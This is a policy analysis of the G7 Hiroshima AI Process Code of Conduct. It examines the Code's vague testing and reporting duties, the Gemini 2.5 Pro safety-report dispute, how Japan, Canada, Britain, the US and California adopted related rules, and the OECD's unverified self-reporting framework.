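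The Code has no provision for capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Leading developers promised to set such thresholds, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the Code, developers should test whether their models help people make biological weapons, but it does not specify what result should delay a release.

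The Code sets no deadline for publishing the transparency report after a release, and practice varied even within one company. According to Pistillo and Stix, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the system card in August, but published the card for its next model, o1-preview, on the day of release.

The Code mentions organisations that "may endorse" it but contains no procedure for endorsement, so companies found their own ways to express support. Inflection AI wrote a blog post supporting all eleven actions. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, Anthropic stated that it supported the Code, which would "inform our development and deployment practices".

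Informed people disagree about whether any companies signed up to the Code. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies had not acceded to it. Pistillo and Stix wrote that none of the companies in the Seoul commitments had explicitly endorsed it, but at least two of them, Inflection AI and Anthropic, had endorsed it. Fortune (2025) described it as a code "signed in October 2023", which seems too strong.

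**A verifier and penalties.** The Code has neither, so a developer that ignores it loses nothing except perhaps some of its reputation.

### Has this developer broken the Code?

A hypothetical company illustrates these gaps. It has endorsed the Code and has just built one of the most capable models on the market. Its staff spend a month red-teaming the model, find that it is too willing to write malicious software, and add a filter. The company then releases the model without anyone outside the company having tested it.

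The company has probably departed from **Action 1**. The text refers to "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", which most naturally means that a developer should use both kinds. The company could reply that the heading requires only "appropriate" measures and that its own staff were enough for the risks. That defence would be plausible for a small translation model, but it is much weaker for one of the most capable models available, particularly one that had just proved good at writing malware. But the Code contains no definition that would prove the company wrong if it insisted that the remaining risk is reasonable.

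A developer that never checked whether its model could copy itself may still have kept to the Code, since developers have to consider the seven risks only "as appropriate".

**Action 2** concerns what happens after release, so a company can meet it without having used outside testers beforehand. The company would fall short if it stopped watching for misuse, but it doesn't have to pay bounties for reporting vulnerabilities.

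Under **Action 3**, the company should publish the results of its red-teaming, even if only its own staff did the testing. An honest report would show readers that no outsider took part. Because there is no deadline, the company has not clearly broken Action 3 if it says that the report will follow in a few months, but it has if it never publishes one.

Similarly, under **Action 4** the company should belong to some forum for sharing good practices, but it can decide whether telling a government about the malware problem is appropriate, and it doesn't have to do so before release.

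Under **Action 5**, developers should implement their risk policies as well as disclose them. If the company committed in its published policy to external tests for its strongest models, it has broken both that commitment and Action 5. It has not broken Action 5 in this way if the policy does not mention external tests, so a developer that promises less runs less risk of breaking the Code.

The remaining actions hardly affect the case. The company might cite **Action 6** as a reason for keeping outsiders away from the model, but testers can usually send questions to a model without holding its weights. **Action 7** is about marking content, and **Actions 8 and 9** concern the company's research and priorities in general. Under **Action 10**, the G7 encourages but does not require the use of international standards for testing. **Action 11** includes tests for leaks of confidential data as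 a possible measure, but the company's own staff can run them.

So there is one probable breach, of Action 1, and the company can dispute it. Nobody has the job of settling the argument.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute in 2025 concerned Action 3. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that Google had still not published the report, although it had described it as "forthcoming" a week earlier. They wrote that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul. They also cited the G7 Code, which they said Google had committed to follow.

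Google then published a six-page model card. According to Fortune, a spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, called the card's information on safety tests "meager". In August, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

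Google can reasonably argue that it complied with the wording of the G7 Code, since it did publish a report and Action 3 sets no deadline. But the critics have the better argument about the Code's purpose. The report is supposed to help people use a system appropriately, and people were using this one for several weeks without it. A promise to report publicly on a new product would lose most of its value if the company could publish the report whenever it liked.

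Bankston concluded that lawmakers would have to write clear, enforceable transparency requirements if companies kept falling short. The episode shows that a voluntary code can have some effect without a regulator, because critics could quote a specific promise from it. But the critics relied at least as much on the White House and Seoul commitments, which companies had clearly made.

### Arguments for and against the vague wording

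The Code's lack of precise testing rules is defensible, because nobody in 2023 knew how to write them for large models. The White House document called the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry". A detailed list of required tests might have been out of date within a year, and developers could have passed every test on it while missing a new danger.

Flexible wording also suits a code meant for very different organisations. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House pledges for placing the same duties on companies with different roles. For example, some of the companies that promised to protect model weights largely did not develop models. Phrases such as "where appropriate" are one way to avoid this problem, although saying which duties apply to whom would be clearer.

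Wang and colleagues also describe advantages of voluntary measures in general. Companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. For example, a company that doesn't face fines may be more open, because it has less reason to ask its lawyers how little it can disclose.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that a text like the Code can have legal effects even though it is not law. Two companies can refer to it in a contract, and a court may take it into account when deciding whether a developer was careless. However, a judge would have trouble deciding anything based on a phrase like "appropriate measures". The same article finds that the Code is not specific enough to guide developers in practice, and recommends standard formats for transparency reports and incident sharing, as well as common procedures for audits.

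Christodorescu and colleagues reasonably find the Code relatively specific compared with most statements of AI principles, because it identifies who is responsible and what they should do. For example, the Code refers to model weights, access limits and insider threats, while the OECD AI Principles of 2019 state that systems should be secure. The Code's wording seems vague only when someone tries to check compliance with it.

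The best evidence of how companies do when someone checks their commitments comes from the White House pledges. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

These results are relevant to the Code, which shares much of the pledges' wording. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. The average score for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the risks named in the pledges.

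These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they may understate what companies did. A firm might protect its model weights well but prefer not to describe how. The study also cannot show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior, because the companies might have taken the same steps without them.

The pledges were also difficult to score. Two researchers rated each company independently and initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main cause. On the question of whether a company protects children, Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If two researchers with a detailed scoring guide read the pledges differently, companies and the public probably will too, and the same should be true of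 the Code.

The defence is convincing for only some of the Code's vagueness. In 2023 experts did not agree on which tests a developer should run or what level of risk was tolerable, so it was sensible to leave those questions open. But the G7 did not need scientific progress to set a date for a transparency report or to provide a list for companies to sign. Leaving these out was a political choice by governments that had been unable to agree on oversight.

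Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making future commitments of this kind could publish a report six months later, stating what they had done about each commitment and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

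## Guidelines, pledges and laws in Japan, Canada, Britain and the United States

Each government can implement the Code in its own way, so the Code's influence is hard to trace. A government that promotes safety testing may be doing so because of its G7 commitment, or it may have planned to anyway. Publication dates help show which is the case.

In their 2024 comparison of the Code with members' policies, Habuka and Socol de la Osa matched it with one document from each jurisdiction. For the four countries outside the EU, they chose these:

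| Country | Document | Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business | April 2024 | Same definition as the Code |
| Canada | Voluntary code on advanced generative AI | September 2023 | Generative AI that people can adapt to many uses |
| Britain | Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety | October 2023 | General-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day |
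| United States | White House pledges | July 2023 | Generative AI models, with no definition |

Of the four countries, only Japan published its guidelines after the G7 published the Code on 30 October 2023. Canada, Britain and the United States published their documents earlier, Britain by only three days, so these can't be implementations of the Code, even where they resemble it. Officials in several capitals were working on the same problem in the same months, and the American document clearly influenced the Code.

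Habuka and Socol de la Osa also use a loose standard for matches in their comparison. For example, they match the Code's action on risk-management policies with the White House pledge on sharing information between companies and governments, which is a different subject. Their finding of high interoperability is therefore more about topics than about what a company would have to do.

They suggested that governments could refer to the Code formally in their own rules, copy its content or harmonise particular parts. In 2024 all four countries seemed to have opportunities to do this. Canada had an AI bill before parliament, Japan's ruling party had proposed a law, Britain planned to update its document by the end of the year, and members of the US Congress had introduced more than 105 AI bills. Of the four, only Japan has since referred to the Code in official guidance under a national law.

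### Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

Japan put the Code into its domestic guidance within six months. On 19 April 2024 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024), which merged three older sets of guidelines. The ministries revised the document in 2025 and in March 2026.

The guidelines are not binding. In *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the ministries say that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might hold back innovation. They also say AI could help with Japan's labour shortage.

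The ministries divide businesses into three roles. Developers build AI systems, providers turn them into products and services, and business users use them in their work. One company can have several roles. According to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), from a Japanese law firm, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and offers the system to customers is both a developer and a provider. The G7 ministers did not sort their principles by role, so Japan's guidelines are more useful in this respect than the G7 text they draw on.

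Japan's AI Guidelines for Business include the Process's twelve Guiding Principles in Part 2, which is for all businesses, and its Code in Part 3, which is for developers. Most of the remaining guidance covers ordinary AI as well as the most advanced systems, and centres on ten principles of Japan's own, such as safety, fairness and fair competition. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) lists the Process as one of the sources of these ten principles, alongside older Japanese guidelines and documents from the OECD, UNESCO, the EU and the United States.

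In 2025 the ministries added a passage on the OECD's Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which companies publicly describe how they apply the Code. They wrote that developers following the Code "are expected to participate", according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). By March 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that had submitted reports were Japanese companies. Japan has few of the leading AI developers, so this large share may partly reflect the government's encouragement.

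### The AI Promotion Act

In February 2024 Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed going further, with a law for advanced foundation models that have a significant impact on society. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, it would have required developers to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of their models' specifications. The list resembled the White House pledges, and the two scholars thought the Code could help put the measures into practice.

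The law that parliament passed in May 2025 contains none of these duties. Its main purpose is to promote AI, as its English title suggests (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, 2025). The law sets up a headquarters in the cabinet, chaired by the prime minister, and requires the government to adopt a national AI plan. It came fully into force in September 2025.

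The provisions most relevant to the Code are these:

- **Article 13** requires the government to establish guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms". The article does not identify the norms, and the Act does not mention the Process by name.
- **Article 7** applies to businesses that develop, provide or use AI. They should try to become more efficient and create new industries by using it, and they "must cooperate" with the government's measures.
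- **Article 16** has the government analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests. It can then give guidance and advice to companies and others, provide information, or take "other necessary measures".

The state therefore has little power over an uncooperative developer. The Act gives it no power to fine or inspect a company, demand test results, or stop a release. The headquarters can ask a company for help when it finds this "particularly necessary", but the company faces no penalty for refusing.

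The government must review the Act in light of international trends and other changes, which could lead to stricter rules. For now, the Act's firmest requirement concerning international norms is that the government write guidelines that reflect them.

### The guideline of December 2025

The cabinet's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted its *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* on 19 December 2025. The government approved the national AI plan four days later, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers.

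The guideline is for everyone from ministries to ordinary citizens, and it covers foreign companies as well as Japanese ones. It calls for voluntary efforts and deliberately sets no single standard for what is appropriate. It also calls on businesses to use international norms, and a footnote gives the Code and the Guiding Principles as examples. Another footnote recommends the Reporting Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The headquarters suggests that companies could gain a competitive advantage by using these and publicising that they do.

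Japan's Act is therefore connected to the Code only indirectly and weakly. The Act requires the government to issue guidelines, but the resulting guideline is voluntary and mentions the Code only in a footnote, as an example.

Some of the content is close to the Code's. The headquarters considers it "desirable" to combine internal tests with independent external ones, using techniques such as red-teaming. Japan thus treats external testing as a recommendation, whereas the Code left its status unclear.

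The guideline goes further than the Code on training data. Developers and other businesses should show users the sources, such as websites, that a system used for its answer. If someone asks them to disclose training data, they should respond as fully as they can, or at least consider the request sincerely if the data are a trade secret. Companies whose AI has a significant social impact should also try to find ways for rights holders to share in the benefits. These requests are voluntary, so companies can decline them, and they are easier to meet than the legal duty that Yutaka Matsuo criticised in 2023.

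The guideline also covers the government's own use of AI, which the G7 framework largely left out. Under the guideline, each ministry should appoint an official responsible for AI governance, and the government should keep the basis for its decisions as clear as possible when it uses AI.

### From "comply with" to "refer to"

When the two ministries revised the business guidelines in March 2026, they weakened their recommendation of the Code. Their marked-up copy of *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) shows that developers of advanced AI systems "should comply with" the Code in the 2025 version but are "encouraged to refer to" it in the 2026 version. The appendix containing the Code was titled "Matters to be observed in developing advanced AI systems", and now it just has the Code's name.

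In 2025 the ministries wanted businesses involved in advanced AI systems to comply with the Guiding Principles. Since 2026 they have wanted businesses involved in "all AI systems" to "act in accordance with" them. This covers many more companies, but the principles are still about advanced AI, so it is unclear how the maker of a simple sales-forecasting program should apply a principle on reporting the capabilities of advanced systems.

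The ministries also replaced their own summary of the eleven actions with the Code's text, which is more faithful to what the G7 agreed. The summary was probably easier to use, because the ministries had linked each item to Japan's own principles. For example, they linked risk testing to safety and transparency.

These are provisional English translations of Japanese originals, so a change in a single verb is weak evidence. Neither version was binding. But the appendix's new title, like the new verb, suggests that the government is asking less of its own developers than it did a year earlier, which is odd given that it chaired the negotiations on the Code.

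The December guideline may explain the change. In it, the headquarters called for revising other domestic guidelines to be consistent with it, and "comply with" was stronger than any phrase the headquarters had used about the Code.

In the rest of the revision, the ministries added guidance on AI agents, which act autonomously to achieve a goal, and on "physical AI" such as self-driving vehicles and mobile robots, according to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter. Under this guidance, companies should build human judgment into these systems and give them only the permissions they need. The Code mentions tool use among the risks to test for but has no specific guidance on agents.

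### What a company risks in Japan

A company would not break Japanese law by ignoring the Code. The best-known duty the Act places on companies is to cooperate with the government, and a company can hardly breach it by ignoring advice that the government calls voluntary.

If the company's system harmed people, the government could look into the case under Article 16 and advise the company to change its practices. Chambers says the government may also publicly name a company that violates its obligations under the Act. Article 16 does not expressly mention naming companies, so that power would have to come from its general wording on providing information and taking other measures. If Chambers is right, Japan has a mild form of the public naming that the EU wanted for the Code in 2023, but it applies only to breaches of the Act, and ignoring the Code does not breach the Act.

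The ministries mention only commercial consequences, warning in the preface to the business guidelines that a company may lose business opportunities if society considers its efforts inappropriate or insufficient.

### Canada: a voluntary code and a failed bill

Canada published its voluntary code in September 2023, about a month before the G7 published its own. The government presented it as a temporary measure until parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and as a contribution to the G7's discussions. The code has six principles: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness.

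The Canadian and G7 codes overlap because they deal with the same risks and because Canadian officials were helping to negotiate the G7's code while they wrote their own. The Canadian code is better in two respects. It includes commitments for "managers" of AI systems, meaning organisations that put a system into operation, while the G7's code is only for developers. Canada also let companies sign its code and published the names of those that did.

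The main weakness of Canada's code is the lack of leading developers among its signatories. Pistillo and Stix looked at the companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, a group that included all the leading developers. Nine of them had also made the earlier White House pledges, but only two, IBM and the Toronto developer Cohere, had signed Canada's code. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had not signed it as of December 2024. Many of the other signatories are Canadian firms that do not build the most advanced models, such as BlackBerry and the telecoms company Telus.

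Signatories commit to publishing enough information for experts to judge whether they have dealt with the risks. This is a good standard for a transparency report, and arguably clearer than the G7's "meaningful information". But it has little effect on the most capable models if their developers have not signed.

The bill would have mattered more because it included requirements for "high-impact" AI systems and fines for breaking them. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger package, Bill C-27. Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw it as a chance to turn principles like the Code's into enforceable rules, and grouped Canada with the EU as jurisdictions moving toward binding law.

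That classification is now out of date. The bill lapsed in January 2025, along with all other unfinished government bills, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued parliament. Mark Carney's government, which took office that March, appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon. He said the government would not bring the bill back in its old form, and he put more emphasis on AI's economic benefits and less on regulation.

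A company that ignored the G7 Code would therefore face no consequence in Canada for doing so. Even a company that signed Canada's own code and then broke it would face no penalty under that code. Other Canadian laws still apply to AI companies. For example, the federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2023, but the outcome of such a case depends on whether the company handled personal data lawfully.

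### Britain: testing by agreement

Britain published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023 to prepare for its summit at Bletchley Park. It describes practices developers could adopt, including model evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring for misuse. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found the document highly compatible with the Code.

It also covers capability thresholds, which the Code leaves out, under the name "responsible capability scaling". On this point, British policy was ahead of the G7's, and the Seoul commitments drew more on the Bletchley summit than on the Hiroshima Process.

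Britain's most distinctive measure is the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before release. This gives developers a way to get the independent external testing described in Action 1, but the institute would probably exist even if the G7 had never written a code.

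The institute relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to demand a model or block its release. In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute had helped to test, lawmakers could only complain that the safety report was late, because Britain had no rule requiring a safety report.

Voluntary agreement has also failed in Britain, at least on AI and copyright. The government tried to broker a code of practice between technology companies and rights holders, but the talks had collapsed by early 2024. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggested that Britain could use the G7 Code to inform its stalled work. This seems optimistic for copyright, because the two sides disagreed about permission, which Action 11 does not address.

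Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, promised to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but had not passed a law to do so by December 2026. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI in fields such as data protection, finance and medicine, under a policy that the previous government began.

A company that ignored the Code would face no legal consequence in Britain either. If it also refused to work with the AI Security Institute, it might damage its relationship with a government that buys and promotes AI. That would hurt some companies, but it is an informal penalty and hard to measure.

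### The United States: an order and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day that G7 leaders welcomed the Code. The White House said the order supported Japan's leadership of the Process, but the order was not a means of carrying out the Code. The administration had been preparing it for months, and its duties on developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

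Still, for a time the order came closer than anything in the other three countries to making part of the Code compulsory. It required developers of the largest models to give the federal government the results of their red-teaming, whereas under the Code they should share safety information with public authorities only "as appropriate".

The Commerce Department had to work out the details. According to Pistillo and Stix, it proposed that companies report every quarter and answer follow-up questions that could go beyond the red-team results. At the end of 2024 it was still unclear how much companies would have to report before releasing a model. Under a quarterly schedule, the government could easily have learned of a dangerous capability after the public had access to it.

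The order also led the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to issue voluntary guidance recommending that developers share the results of tests they ran before deployment.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had adopted a final reporting rule. Three days later he signed a new order making American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and requiring agencies to identify measures under the old order that hindered that goal. The government kept its AI safety institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Like its British counterpart, it tests models by agreement with their developers.

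The repeal shows a weakness of using executive orders to implement an international commitment. Because Biden had imposed the duty without Congress, Trump could remove it just as easily. Neither imposing nor removing the duty affected whether the United States was complying with the Code.

Congress had not passed a general law on advanced AI by December 2026, and a developer that ignored the Code would face no federal penalty for doing so.

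### California's disclosure law

The strictest counterpart to the Code in these four countries is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

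The law covers several of the same subjects as the Code, but with deadlines and fines:

| Subject | G7 Code | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk policies | Developers should adopt and disclose them | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Capability thresholds | Not covered | The framework must explain how the developer sets and applies them |
| Public reports | One for each significant release, with no deadline | Developers must publish one by the time they release a new model |
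| Incidents | Developers should share information, with no deadline | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Model weights | Secure storage and limited access | The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

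In other respects the law is narrower than the Code. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and leaves out bias, disinformation and copyright. It does not require external testing, although large developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

The hypothetical company from the previous section, which released a powerful model after only internal tests, could therefore comply by disclosing that nobody outside the company had tested it. But a large developer that released a new model weeks before publishing a report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now risk a fine if the model exceeded the computing limit.

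There is little sign that this law came from the Process. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. Legislators based the new bill partly on the group's report and on safety policies that leading companies had already published. The law does require large developers to explain how they take international standards into account, and they could mention the Code in that explanation but don't have to.

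New York followed in December 2025 with a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has also wanted Congress to override them. If either effort succeeded, American developers could again be left with only voluntary commitments.

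### Claiming to follow the Code

A company that publicly promises to follow the Code and then doesn't may be in a worse legal position than one that never made the promise, because all four countries have laws against misleading consumers. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has long treated a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, even where no law required the promise.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that falsely advertised its model as tested in accordance with the Code. A regulator would have an easier case if the company had made a specific claim, such as that independent experts had tested the model. A general statement of support would be much harder to use against the company, which could cite the Code's repeated qualifier "as appropriate".

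This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep their clients' endorsements vague. It also makes the Code's legal value depend partly on how precisely companies describe what they do.

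## 2024: the OECD designs a way to monitor the Code

By the end of 2023, the G7 governments had promised proposals for monitoring the Code but had not made any. Over the next fourteen months, the OECD developed a public questionnaire for this purpose.

### From Trento to a draft questionnaire

Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024. The industry and technology ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March. In an annex to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), known as the Trento declaration, they planned to "identify, develop, and introduce" ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code. The plan to introduce them went further than the promise in the Code.

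The ministers also wanted to monitor only organisations that had voluntarily committed to the Code, so developers that ignored it would not be monitored. Their aims were to make developers more accountable and to understand the Code's "impact and effectiveness".

The G7's working group of digital officials asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the Code. Trento's open-ended "tools and mechanisms" became "a reporting framework" in the leaders' communiqué from Apulia in June, which the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* quotes. The leaders also wanted a brand to promote the Code, according to Digital Watch's *G7 Italy summit unveils AI action plan*.

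Seventeen organisations advised on the design, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Fourteen were companies or parts of companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. The other three were DFKI, a German AI research centre; LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory; and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation.

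It made sense to involve the companies, because they knew which questions they could answer and could ignore a form they disliked. But involving them also gave them a say in how probing the questions would be, and it didn't guarantee that they would take part. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 had filed a report by late November 2025.

### The pilot

The OECD tested a draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives the starting date as 9 July, probably a misprint, since the OECD and the ministers' statement both give 19 July.

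Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including start-ups, large technology companies, universities and consultants who audit AI systems. Five of the countries were G7 members (Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States), and the others were Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. No organisation from France or Italy took part, even though Italy was running the project.

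The draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), followed the Code action by action. It had 53 numbered questions, of which 25 were yes-or-no, mostly with space to elaborate. Participants had to fill in and submit the form in one session.

The OECD kept the answers confidential so that participants would be candid, and published a summary of their feedback, the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Participants liked the draft's broad coverage and its close match with the Code. They also had many complaints, and the final version dealt with only some of them:

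| Request | Organisations | Outcome in version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | 39 numbered questions, with some overlap |
| Allow more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and links | 13 | A new online form, in which companies can link to documents |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No page limits, and no examples in the questionnaire |
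| Explain key terms | 9 | No glossary in the questionnaire |
| Align the form with other voluntary schemes, such as the Seoul and White House commitments | 6 | Some shared subjects, but no question on capability thresholds |
| Clarify how the OECD would use and share answers | 6 | Full publication |

The number of questions fell from 53 to 39, but the form shrank by less than that because the OECD often put several questions under one number. Question 1e, for example, covers risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who disclose vulnerabilities. If these are counted separately throughout the form, version 1 still has more than 50 questions. Some of the repetition also remained. In section 6, companies describe how they advance research on safety, security and trustworthiness, and two questions later they describe the research projects they take part in on the same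 subjects.

The nine organisations that wanted definitions had named "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents" as unclear. For "unreasonable risks", the OECD kept a question from the pilot that asks each company for its own definition. The answers may be informative, but two companies can both report having dealt with all unreasonable risks and mean different things.

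Bogen and colleagues report that the OECD defines "advanced AI systems" as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. This is close to the OECD's definition of any AI system, and seems to include spam filters.

The OECD was firmer about publication. Some participants wanted a choice of disclosure levels, including one that would show the public only aggregate results, and four worried about revealing commercially sensitive information. In version 1, the OECD publishes every report in full and tells companies to leave out anything confidential.

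The OECD also added a question on whether companies provide information about the sources of their training data, including how they obtain data labelling. This goes beyond the Code. But it dropped a question about the stages of a system's life at which companies run evaluations. That is a loss because the Code emphasises testing before release, although companies still have to describe how they test whether a model is ready to leave development.

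### Version 1

The ministers discussed the pilot in Cernobbio on 15 October. In the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), they said they aimed to advance the framework by the end of the year and to develop the brand that would identify participating organisations. On 23 December, about a week before its term ended, the G7 Italian Presidency announced in *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024) that the text was final.

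The OECD launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025 (OECD, 2025). Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it. Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Meta and Mistral AI, which had both advised on the design, were not among them.

The OECD had reorganised the questions by theme. Each section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has a heading that lists the actions it covers:

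| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
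| 6. Research and investment in safety and in reducing societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The sections cover all eleven actions, but a reader can no longer look up a company's answers action by action. Action 3, on public reports about models, appears only in section 3, but Action 4, on sharing information about risks and incidents, is spread across four sections. The section headings also list the actions only approximately. For instance, section 1 includes a question about rewards for disclosing vulnerabilities, which come under Action 2, but its heading omits that action.

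Most of the questions are open-ended. A company can describe one model or its practices as a whole, at any length. It can answer many of the questions in general terms, because they begin with "How does your organization" or "Does your organization" and do not require figures or dates.

An organisation can circulate a Word copy of the questionnaire among its staff, but it has to submit its answers through an online form, which it can now save and finish later. The OECD estimates that this takes three to four hours, depending on how readily available the information is. That is about five or six minutes per question, which seems realistic only for a company that has already written down its policies.

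The OECD accepts reports from organisations based in any country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. This makes Japanese and American developers eligible but excludes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Organisations must answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then publishes the report on its website under the organisation's name.

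The first reports were due by 15 April 2025, and the OECD has accepted others on a rolling basis since then. The OECD said in its launch announcement that organisations were "welcome" to update their reports annually, but its rules require a new report at least every 12 months. Although filing is voluntary, an organisation that lets its report go out of date can lose its place on the public list.

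### Publication without assessment

Before publishing a report, the OECD's staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true or whether the practices described are good. This was the policy from the start. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a note for lawyers, explained it twelve days after the launch. The OECD has since stated that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication.

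Question 1f covers whether a company uses independent outside experts to assess risks. The hypothetical company that released a powerful model after only internal tests could answer with an honest "no" or a false "yes", and the OECD would publish either answer. If the company answered "no", the OECD could still list it under the brand, with its name and logo.

Under the OECD's rules, a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code, but a customer who sees a company's logo on an OECD website might still mistake it for either.

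The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for providing false information or acting in a way that is "not in line with its submission". It can also request supporting documents, which it does not publish. The OECD does not routinely look for false statements, so a journalist, a competitor or a former employee would probably have to find one and complain before it used these powers.

The rules do not explain why reports are not assessed. The most likely reason is political, since even the United States, which had opposed oversight in 2023, could accept a questionnaire. An assessor would also have needed criteria, and the Code has no pass mark. Finally, the scheme is voluntary, and more companies might have refused to take part if they had risked a bad grade from an international organisation.

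When it announced the pilot, the OECD (2024) argued that a common questionnaire could make public information easier to compare and simplify reporting for companies that operate in several countries. The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* added that the reports would build public knowledge about managing AI risks.

The OECD can pursue these aims without grading anyone. The Trento ministers' aim of understanding the Code's effectiveness is harder to meet, because even an accurate description of a company's current practices doesn't show what the company would have done without the Code. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the framework was meant to document and compare companies' approaches, not to evaluate how well those approaches work.

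### The alternatives

In October 2023, before the Code was final, the European Commission held a one-week survey on the draft principles that asked how monitoring should work. Respondents could choose one or more of four options: an internationally trusted organisation, national organisations, self-assessment or no monitoring. The OECD's system is essentially self-assessment, with an international organisation publishing the results.

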